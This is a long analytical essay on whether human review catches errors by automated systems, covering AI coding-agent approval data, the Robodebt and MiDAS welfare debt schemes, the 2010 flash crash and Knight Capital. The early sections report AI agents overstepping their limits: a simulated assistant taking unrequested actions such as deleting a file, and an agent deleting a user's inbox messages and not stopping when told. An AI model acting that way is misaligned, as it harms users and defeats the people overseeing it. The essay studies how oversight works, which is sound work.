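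Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that more experienced Claude Code users turn on full automatic approval more often, but also interrupt the agent more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. New users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and more experienced users did so in about 9%.

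One reading is that people gradually give up on oversight, switching off the prompts because they tire of them and find that little goes wrong. The rise in interruptions doesn't rule this out, because many interruptions have nothing to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about preventing harm, although some of the corrections may have prevented it. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input.

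Anthropic prefers a second interpretation, in which people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when needed. Someone who is asked to approve every action can stop the agent by refusing, so they rarely need to interrupt it until they let it run on its own. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers offers some support. In it, 57% said they watched their agents' output and intervened when needed, and 34% said they had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command.

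New and experienced users may also differ in more than experience. Anthropic published the data on 18 February 2026, and they cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the publication date was averaging about five a day, and these heavy users may have been keener on automatic approval from the start. The charts track automatic approval and interruptions separately, so the people who interrupt more may not be the ones who turned on automatic approval. The second reading is a plausible account of how habits change, but the data don't show whether people catch as many errors by watching as they did by approving actions.

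The 93% figure doesn't show whether reviewers catch wrong actions either. If 20 of 1,000 prompts are for wrong actions, an excellent reviewer might refuse all 20, plus 50 harmless actions that weren't needed. An inattentive reviewer might refuse 70 harmless actions and approve all 20 wrong ones. Both approve 93% of prompts, but their catch rates are 100% and zero.

More generally, if *w* is the share of proposed actions that are wrong, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of harmless actions refused, then:

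acceptance rate = 1 − *wc* − (1 − *w*)*f*

The acceptance rate limits the share of wrong proposals that reviewers could have stopped, but doesn't show how many they did stop. Reviewers can't stop more wrong proposals than they refuse in total. If they refused 7% of all proposals and 20% were wrong, they could have stopped at most 35% of the wrong ones. If 2% were wrong, they could have stopped all of them.

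### A measured catch rate

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people stop an assistant from overreaching. People from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching ones, and 12 of the 34 approved the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet.

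For another 44 people, an AI model cleared eight routine actions in advance, leaving ten prompts that included all seven unrequested actions. This group spent longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds against 8, but blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions, fewer than expected if too many prompts were the problem. Sixteen of the 44 approved deleting the timesheet, which was no better than in the other group.

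A third group set its own rules before the day began, mostly telling the assistant to ask. They saw about 11 prompts each and approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This was the highest approval rate of the three groups, but their rules had already settled some cases, so their prompts weren't quite the same as the other groups'.

This weakens the argument that people will review carefully if a system seldom asks. It isn't decisive, because the exercise took only a few minutes, too short for much fatigue to build up, and nobody stood to lose a real file. Unrequested actions also aren't always harmful. Thirty of the 34 people who approved everything by hand allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, their catch rate would have been about 68%. But the experiment suggests that cutting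 the number of prompts isn't enough if people don't recognise what is wrong with the ones that remain.

### Why interrupting can come too late

Watching an agent works only if stopping it still helps. If the marketplace's software starts closing the wrong accounts, a supervisor who notices after ten closures can halt it and reopen them. If it is permanently deleting records, the supervisor can save only the records it hasn't reached, and if a single command deletes them all, the supervisor can't save any. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from her inbox and did not stop when she told it to.

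Watching instead of approving could therefore be reasonable for most actions but dangerous for a few. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public API, which other companies use to build products, were irreversible. Requiring approval only for those would mean about eight prompts per thousand actions. The estimate relies on Claude's classification of each action, and Anthropic counts sending an email to a customer as irreversible, so a company with different work or a different definition could get a very different number.

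### Remedies for inattentive reviewers

Adding a second reviewer may do little to reduce errors. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students the same kind of flight task and fallible aid as before, with 48 working alone and the rest in pairs. The second crew member was supposed to help monitor the instruments while also solving multiplication problems. Pairs made about as many errors as individuals. Adding the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions made no significant difference, and neither did training that told students they must check every instruction.

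Training that explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Students who received it still followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions (43%), compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. A wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas avoiding omissions means watching the instruments even when the aid gives no prompt. The trained students began the task soon after the training, so it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

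Holding people responsible has had mixed results. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which filming people while they searched improved their detection overall, but rare targets remained harder to find than common ones. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 developers worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of the seven types of action, they reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did, although they might be expected to take the most care.

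Reviewers could also decide before seeing the software's recommendation, as the dermatologists, pathologists and cadets did. None of those studies included a group that saw the advice first, so they can't show how much this helps. In a related approach to visual search, people had to pick the item most like the target in every image, even when there was no target. This eliminated the extra misses that occur when targets are rare, but the extra misses returned when other researchers also asked whether the chosen item really was a target. Deciding first also loses much of the time the recommendation was meant to save, so the marketplace might require it only for permanent deletions.

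Planted errors look more promising. Becker and colleagues had students search for rare letters, and mixed in extra trials that each contained a target the researchers pointed out afterwards. In one experiment, detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant increase in false alarms. But the benefit depended on the planted targets resembling the real ones. In another experiment, students searched for two different letters, and detection of a letter that the researchers never planted did not improve. If the marketplace planted only fraudulent refunds, its clerks might get better at catching those without improving at catching wrongful deletions.

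Airports already do something similar by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and telling screeners immediately when they spot one. Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to help people find rare targets. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each image.

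Planted errors can be used to measure review even if they don't improve it. If a clerk stops 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 80%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. The estimate applies only to errors like the planted ones. The software must never run a planted deletion, even if a clerk approves it. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, objected to this approach in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) because operators who see more failures, even artificial ones, will stop trusting the system. Telling clerks afterwards which cases were tests, as airports do, might limit this loss of trust.

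Another option is to make some prompts harder to dismiss. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital with three levels of alert. Mandatory alerts, which made up fewer than 3% of the total, stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions they flagged, while warnings stopped 54.2% and reminders about 1%. Part of the difference must come from doctors being compelled to comply and from the seriousness of the cases, so these figures don't show that doctors read the mandatory alerts more carefully.

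### The practice that automation removes

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation erodes the skills of the people who supervise it. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves people to handle whatever goes wrong, but people learn to handle problems by doing the routine work. Skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may in effect have become inexperienced. That operator takes over only when something unusual is happening, when the job demands more skill than average.

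Operators also lose their sense of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that people who ran a plant by hand arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone called in by an alarm has no such preparation. Constant monitoring doesn't solve this, because even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a screen where little happens. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't help either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

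An irreversibility threshold could make the loss of practice worse. A clerk who used to handle refunds, closures and deletions knows what an ordinary account looks like, so they may recognise a suspicious deletion request. If the software takes over everything except deletions, the next clerk hired won't have that background. Bainbridge had the same worry about control rooms. She thought the first supervisors were relying on skills from their years of manual work, and that later generations would not have those skills.

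Recent evidence from software development is consistent with her argument but indirect. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they sometimes worked without an agent because they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill, and 59% found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written. These answers suggest that developers see a risk, but they don't measure any loss of ability. A direct test would compare how well the same people work unaided before and after months of relying on an agent.

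Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that wasn't possible. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators have so few chances to intervene. The marketplace could apply this by having clerks decide a random sample of refunds and closures each week without seeing the software's recommendation. This would take up some of the time that automation saves, but the clerks would stay in practice, and the marketplace could compare their decisions with the software's.

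## Benefit and debt decisions issued without review

Even a distracted reviewer stops some wrong actions, but in the 2010s two governments used software to accuse people who had claimed benefits, without human review. Under its Robodebt scheme, Australia unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to accuse tens of thousands of unemployed workers of fraud, and later withdrew most of the accusations. Almost all of these actions were reversible in principle, since an agency can cancel a debt and return the money. But both governments took years to do so, and by then some people had suffered harm that a refund could not repair.

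### How Robodebt created false debts

Australian unemployment and student benefits depend on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which recipients report every fortnight. Employers, however, may give the tax office only a single total for the whole financial year. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, describes how the Robodebt system, between July 2015 and November 2019, divided the tax office's figure evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the averaged figure implied an overpayment and the person didn't explain the difference, the system raised a debt.

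Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, in 13 fortnightly payments of A$2,000. She then loses her job and spends the next 13 fortnights on benefits, correctly reporting no income. Her employer tells the tax office only that it paid her A$26,000 that year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 every fortnight while on benefits.

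A simplified benefit might pay A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Someone earning A$1,000 a fortnight would receive only A$150, so the system would reclaim A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,850. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to A$6,435, even though she owes nothing.

The annual total in this example was correct, so the error was easy to miss. The woman could log on, see A$26,000, confirm it and trigger the debt. Employers didn't have to give dates more precise than the financial year. If hers had reported that she worked only until December, averaging would have done no damage, because the system would have spread the money over the right 13 fortnights.

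Averaging gives the right answer for people with steady pay, but many people on benefits have irregular pay. The Conversation's *Why Robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* points out that students were especially exposed because the academic and tax years don't coincide. The department that ran the scheme had evidence of the problem before the scheme began. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), a 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The method almost never produced the correct amount, though some of the differences may have been small and the figure doesn't show how many people owed nothing.

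### The check that Robodebt removed

The government had matched welfare and tax records for years, but only to choose which files a person should examine. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) quotes at length from the overview of the Australian royal commission's 2023 report, which describes the old procedure. Each year, compliance officers examined about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. They looked for an explanation in the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to provide more specific payment records. For the woman who lost her job in December, one answer from her employer would probably have ended the inquiry.

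Robodebt dropped that inquiry. The first plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which officers would have needed about 43 years to review at the old rate. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, equal to the number of files it used to review in a year.

The department had previously needed evidence that a debt existed, but now the recipient had to supply evidence that it didn't, for periods as far back as five years. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or wouldn't help, and some recipients didn't want to tell an old employer that they had been on benefits.

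The scheme worked like a veto during a delay, and only the accused person could object. Many didn't know they had a deadline, because the department wrote to whatever address it had on file, which could be years out of date. It deliberately left its compliance division's phone number off the letters to push people online. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had good reason to expect that most people wouldn't respond. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging.

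### Warnings before and after the launch

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised in late 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The department told the Department of Human Services, which was designing the scheme, that it would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change, which the Royal Commission called false.

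Expected savings were a large part of the reason. The government forecast that the wider package of measures would save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and this forecast depended on keeping staff out of the process. The summary by the Attorney-General's Department describes a "powerful drive for savings" and a feeling among officials that they had to "just get it done".

The next warning came from the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions. By 30 May 2017, it had rejected averaging as the basis for a debt about 29 times. The Department of Human Services corrected the debts in those cases but kept averaging other recipients' income. It didn't appeal, though doing so would have brought the question closer to a binding answer. The tribunal didn't publish first-level decisions, so other recipients and their advisers had little chance of learning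 about these rulings.

In August 2018, outside solicitors sent the government draft advice that income averaging was not permissible, but the government never had it finalised. In 2019, a recipient, Masterton, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. A second challenge, *Amato*, succeeded that November, after the government's most senior legal adviser had also concluded that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The government accepted that the debt was invalid and stopped raising debts on averaged income alone.

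Courts have been more cautious about what individual officials knew. Justice Murphy, approving a first settlement in 2021, thought that ministers and senior officials should have realised that averaging was unreliable, but saw little evidence that they knew it was unlawful. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers hadn't seen. These led to a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires that an official knew an act was unlawful or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government settled this claim too, so no court has tried it. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) notes that misfeasance is hard to prove, but says the scheme had become clearly unlawful by 2017 at the latest and ran for another two and a half years.

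### What Australia could and couldn't undo

The government unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million of it from about 381,000 people. Once it decided to return the money, it did so fairly quickly, announcing refunds in 2020 and repaying A$707.9 million, or 94%, by the time of the first settlement that November. The debts had been technically reversible throughout, but the people who could reverse them didn't accept until late 2019 that they should.

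A refund in 2020 couldn't put someone who had paid in 2017 back where they started. RNZ (2023) reports that people took out loans, sold their cars or used their savings to pay. The first settlement added A$112 million, mainly in place of interest. The second, which Beach approved in June 2026, added as much as A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. Those who qualify can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which might pay more. Administrators expect to make the last payments in July 2028, almost 12 years after the national launch.

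Repayment on this scale creates further work. *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (Caulfield, 2026) reports that running the second settlement may cost A$60 million and that the company that funded the litigation was appealing over its share by August 2026. Parliament also had to legislate to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests. AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* describes the plan, and OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that the bill passed that September.

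Estimates of the scheme's cost vary because they count different things. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) gives A$565 million, while SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) gives more than A$2.4 billion. The larger figure is almost exactly the sum of the two settlements and the A$1.763 billion in withdrawn debts. If that is how SBS News arrived at it, most of it is money the government never had a right to collect.

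Some of the harm was irreversible. Rhys Cauzzo, 28, took his own life about ten weeks after debt collectors began pursuing him for A$17,000. They had sent him six letters and called him 13 times. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government later refunded what he had paid and reduced the debt to zero. According to the BBC's *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission found at least three known suicides that resulted from the scheme and was confident there were others.

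Nobody knows how many deaths Robodebt caused. McCutchan explains in *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths* that the widely shared figure of 2,030 counts people who died for any reason between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a first letter, out of 925,000 letters sent. The government didn't record causes of death. There were about 6,500 suicides in all of Australia over that period, and a suicide researcher told McCutchan that Robodebt was unlikely to have caused a third of them.

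The 2026 settlement assesses causation case by case. Someone close to a person who died can claim if the demand for money materially contributed to the death and the claimant developed a psychiatric illness as a result. The settlement caps compensation for a claimant's own psychiatric illness at A$50,000. These payments do not come close to offsetting the harm they recognise, and Beach wrote that "no monetary compensation could ever be adequate".

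### MiDAS and automatic findings of fraud

Michigan went further than Australia by automating accusations of dishonesty. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, compared what unemployed workers told the state with what employers reported. A federal appeals court described the process, as the workers alleged it, in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When the records conflicted, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire asking whether they had intentionally given false information. The questionnaire often went to an online account that the worker had no reason to check once their benefits had ended. If the worker didn't answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud.

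Some mismatches came from the same averaging as Robodebt. The workers alleged that MiDAS spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, so that someone who earned $6,500 and then lost their job halfway through the quarter would seem to have earned $500 in each of the 13 weeks. Even a real mismatch can't prove fraud, because fraud requires intent and people make honest mistakes on forms.

A finding of fraud allowed the state to reclaim the benefits and add a penalty of up to four times their value. A worker who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest. If the worker didn't appeal within 30 days, the state could start taking money from their wages and tax refunds. Many workers seem to have learned of the accusation only then.

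MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state re-examined some of them and found that 93% were wrong. It then began a further review of about 28,000 cases. By May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had examined that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). When the agency finished that August, its count had grown to 62,784 findings, of which it had reversed about 70%.

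For the earliest cases, this review came almost four years after the accusation. Workers who wanted compensation for more than the seized money waited longer. They sued in 2015, and the state first argued that they had missed the deadline to sue. In 2019, in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from the day the state took a worker's money rather than from the earlier notice. In 2022 the court ruled that they could seek damages for the denial of a fair process, and the state settled for $20 million that year.

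The state could cancel findings and repay what it had taken, but it couldn't undo the bankruptcies and lost homes that workers have described in lawsuits and to reporters. These accounts are good evidence that false accusations badly hurt particular people. They don't show how many bankruptcies MiDAS caused, because these workers had already lost their jobs and some would have fallen into debt anyway. But a worker who had to pay several times the value of their benefits was much more likely to fall into debt.

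### How far automation bias explains the failures

Automation bias requires a person who could have checked a machine's output but relied on it instead. Most Robodebt debts involved no such person. The officials who designed the scheme don't seem to have over-trusted a computer either, because they had an analysis showing that income averaging was usually wrong and legal advice that it might be unlawful.

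The department's rule that averaged income was enough to establish a debt, together with the reversed burden of proof, explains more of Robodebt than any reviewer's state of mind. If a careful officer had reviewed every debt under that rule, the officer would have found the division correct and approved nearly all of the false debts. If the department had kept the software but allowed a mismatch only to open an inquiry, most of the false debts would never have existed. Economic Justice Australia, a welfare-law group, wanted this limit and told a Senate committee that data matching should "only ever be used as a starting point" (reproduced in barnoldlaw, 2022).

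The scheme's external oversight bodies did show something like over-trust. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the government, reported that the debts the system raised were accurate, given the information available. Ministers cited that report for years. But this was misplaced trust in people, because the Ombudsman was relying on assurances from officials, who had not been fully candid about their own legal advice.

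Automation bias may explain more in Michigan. Staff played some part in 22,589 of the fraud findings, and the agency later reversed 44% of these. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer made alone. Findings involving staff were wrong far less often, but nearly half of them were still wrong. Staff may have deferred to MiDAS, applied the same bad rules, or handled different kinds of cases. These totals aren't enough to distinguish between those explanations.

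In response, the agency promised in autumn 2015 to have employees double-check the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Given the 44% figure, such checks seem likely to help little unless employees are required to look for evidence of intent and have time to do it.

### When an appeal can undo a decision

An appeal undoes a wrong decision only if the person knows about the decision, can gather the evidence and go through the process, and gets a hearing before the harm sets in. These conditions weaken the defence governments could offer for both systems, that anyone who disagreed could appeal. If 40% of wrongly accused people find out in time, half of those can contest the decision, and half of those get a hearing before they lose money, appeals protect one wrongly accused person in ten.

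Neither Australia nor Michigan gave people adequate notice of the decisions against them. UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out that the Robodebt letters didn't explain how the system had calculated a debt, so people couldn't tell whether it was wrong. In Michigan, the state auditor found that the agency had not given accused workers proper notice in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) adds that when people did appeal, the finding of fraud was upheld only 8% of the time.

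The state's own review, which didn't depend on anyone appealing, found almost the same error rate as that 8% implies. Innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal, which could have made MiDAS look less accurate than it was, but people who didn't appeal were apparently about as likely to be innocent as those who did. An agency that treats a low number of appeals as a sign of accuracy is making a serious mistake, particularly if its letters are hard to understand.

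The effort of appealing deters people most when little money is at stake. If the online marketplace's software wrongly kept $5 from each of 100,000 sellers, hardly any would spend an evening on an appeal, and the marketplace would keep most of the $500,000. The Robodebt debts were much larger, often thousands of dollars, but proving them wrong also took more work. The Royal Commission had no doubt that some people paid money they didn't owe because they weren't in a position to show otherwise.

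A large number of decisions can also overload the people who hear appeals. If one in 50 recipients of the 20,000 weekly letters had appealed, the tribunal would have received 400 new cases a week. It could hear only 250, so after a year 7,800 people would have been waiting, and the last of them would have faced a wait of more than seven months. Few people appealed, so the extra work fell on the department instead. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary staff to deal with enquiries, which used up part of the saving.

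Michigan may have had a real backlog later, during the pandemic. Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that the unemployment agency had about 800,000 fraud investigations open in December 2022 and had made no payments on nearly 80% of them. Many of those claims may well have been fraudulent, but a long wait for review harms an honest claimant with rent to pay about as much as a wrong decision does.

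Scale also makes rare consequences likely. An official can reasonably think that a single debt letter won't ruin anybody, but if one wrong debt in 10,000 pushes someone into bankruptcy, 433,000 wrong debts will bankrupt about 43 people. If review had been required only for debts that staff couldn't cancel, all 433,000 would have been issued without it.

Each successful appeal also fixes only one case. The tribunal's rulings, about 29 in all, were a clear sign that the method was faulty, but the department was free to treat them as separate mistakes. It treated deaths the same way. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* quotes the Royal Commission's finding that known deaths may have led to internal reviews of those cases, but not to a "substantive or systemic review" of the scheme.

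Several recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) address these gaps. The commission called for a clear path to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, and a pause in debt recovery while someone disputes the debt, unless the law expressly allows recovery to continue. It also called for the tribunal's successor to publish significant first-level rulings, and for a body with the power to audit automated systems. Audits are the only one of these measures that doesn't depend on a victim coming forward. The pause is probably the most useful for individuals, because it keeps a debt reversible until someone has looked at it.

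Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better than they address the structural causes of such schemes. Carney is the former tribunal member whose published criticism of averaging helped prompt the 2018 legal advice. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) describes newer Australian programmes in which a reviewer who finds a fault can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. Reassessment could correct a wrong date or a missing payslip, but it would not have helped the woman with A$26,000, because repeating the same averaging would have given the same A$1,000 a fortnight.

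## Automated actions faster than human review

Australia and Michigan had years to notice that their software was wrong. Other automated systems can do lasting harm in minutes or seconds, before anyone could read a file or hear an appeal. People can still set limits beforehand and stop the system once it goes wrong, but official investigations into share trading, airliners and air defence show how easily both protections fail. Fighter jets, however, carry a system that has saved lives by taking control without first getting the pilot's approval.

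### The crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices, already down about 4%, fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. In findings published that September, staff of the two federal market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), traced the crash to a large sale of E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of big American companies.

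According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, an investor wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. Its algorithm sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The contracts were worth $4.1 billion (*Flash Crash report released*, 2010).

This rule created a feedback loop. If the market traded 10,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would sell 900 in the next, and if volume jumped to 50,000, it would sell 4,500. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but that afternoon much of it came from high-speed traders passing the same contracts back and forth. The sale took about 20 minutes, while the regulators' staff found that an earlier sale of the same size by the same investor, partly managed by hand, had taken more than five hours.

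FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m., less than half of the roughly 80,000 sold by all investors who weren't seeking quick trading profits. Comparable buyers took only about 50,000. Many people were already nervous that day.

At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at CME, the exchange where E-Minis trade, paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Prices then steadied and began to recover, even though the algorithm kept selling until 2:51. This suggests the pause helped by giving buyers time to return. But this is only one event, and prices might have recovered anyway.

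The pause didn't cover individual shares, where buyers were also disappearing. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made at 60% or more above or below the security's 2:40 price, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

Cancelling a trade doesn't always put people back where they started. Suppose a share worth $40 crashes to $10, and a trader buys it and resells it for $35 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader still owes the second buyer a share, which now costs $40 to replace. The trader loses $5 instead of making $25. The cut-off is also harsh on people just inside it, such as someone who sold that share for $17, 57.5% below its earlier price, and got nothing back.

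### Price bands and trading halts

An exchange can pause trading much more easily than it can reverse trades afterwards, so regulators concentrated on pauses. *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings* called for standard "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices moved too sharply. Since 2013, US exchanges have put price bands around each share. For most large companies, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the share below $95 or above $105. If the lowest price any seller will accept drops to $95 and stays there for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes on every exchange.

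A separate rule stops trading in all shares for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close. A fall of 13% brings another 15-minute stop, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 15-minute stops don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the trading day.

The evidence for these rules is fairly good for mechanical falls, as in 2010, and much weaker for falls that reflect real news. The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and on three of those days the market still closed more than 7% down. Investors had good reason to think companies were worth less, and a pause couldn't change that, so these losses don't show that the halts failed. A committee advising the two regulators had anticipated a related problem. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, it thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might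 be too short when major news was moving prices.

Halts can also do harm. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in volatile shares while its rivals carried on, and Euromoney's *FX comment* reports that regulators initially suspected this mismatch made things worse. All exchanges now pause trading in a share at the same time, but halts in different securities can still interfere with each other. On 24 August 2015, there were nearly 1,300 halts. Many were in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to price a fund while some of the shares it held weren't trading.

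A trading halt may speed up the fall it is meant to stop if people rush to sell before it starts. China introduced market-wide halts on 4 January 2016, at falls of 5% and 7%. The market hit both thresholds that day and again on 7 January, when it closed for the day within half an hour of opening. The regulator then dropped the rule. The thresholds were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had an obvious reason to sell before the second. The US thresholds are further apart, but they don't remove this incentive.

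### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it had installed software incorrectly. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains what happened.

Knight used a program to split each customer's order into smaller orders and send them to exchanges. It was adding new code to this program for a New York Stock Exchange scheme that began that day. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg, so an order with that setting went through properly on seven servers but activated the old function on the eighth.

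Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, so the eighth server kept trading after customers' orders were complete. In the marketplace, this would be like refund software that keeps sending a buyer $80 because it never receives confirmation that the first $80 arrived.

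Knight made more than four million trades from 212 customer orders in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. The average trade was for only about 100 shares, so a reviewer who looked at any one of them would have seen nothing wrong.

From 8:01 that morning, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails containing the error message "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30, so they had almost an hour and a half to act. But Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts or told staff to check them, and staff generally didn't read them. This was quite different from the omission errors in the flight simulator, where students relied on an aid that gave no warning.

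Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen lagged when trading was heavy and didn't show the relevant limits. The position was growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but nobody had connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. If the position had grown at a steady rate, and all of it had gone into that account, Knight would have passed the limit in about a second.

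Engineers then tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which activated Power Peg on those as well. Forty-five minutes was far too short to review four million trades but long enough to disconnect a server, and Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. In such a case, operators should stop the system before diagnosing the fault, and a tested off switch would have helped Knight more than better engineers.

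Most of Knight's trades stood. US exchanges had set narrower and more predictable rules for cancelling trades after the confusion of 2010, and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. Knight had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, at a loss that nearly destroyed the firm. Other investors had meanwhile gained or lost money by trading at distorted prices.

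Knight's failures were illegal under an SEC rule in place since 2010, which required brokers to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders above a preset limit. Knight's staff had concluded that the firm complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under that rule. Price bands would have been only a partial substitute for these controls. In 75 of the 154 stocks, Knight made up a large part of trading and helped move the price by more than 5%, so bands might have paused trading in some of them. In many of the others, Knight could have kept losing money without reaching a band.

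### When reversible steps add up

Knight could have reversed any single trade for a few dollars by making the opposite one, but reversing all of them cost $460 million. An irreversibility threshold applied to each trade separately would have let every one through, so the threshold also needs to apply to the system's cumulative actions. The marketplace could let its software send $80 refunds without human approval but stop it once refunds reach $5,000 in an hour. Knight's $2 million limit shows that the stop has to be automatic.

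The problem was more dangerous in the Boeing 737 MAX, where each step made the next one harder to undo. Software called the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the airliner's nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. It did this by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time, so one faulty sensor could trigger it.

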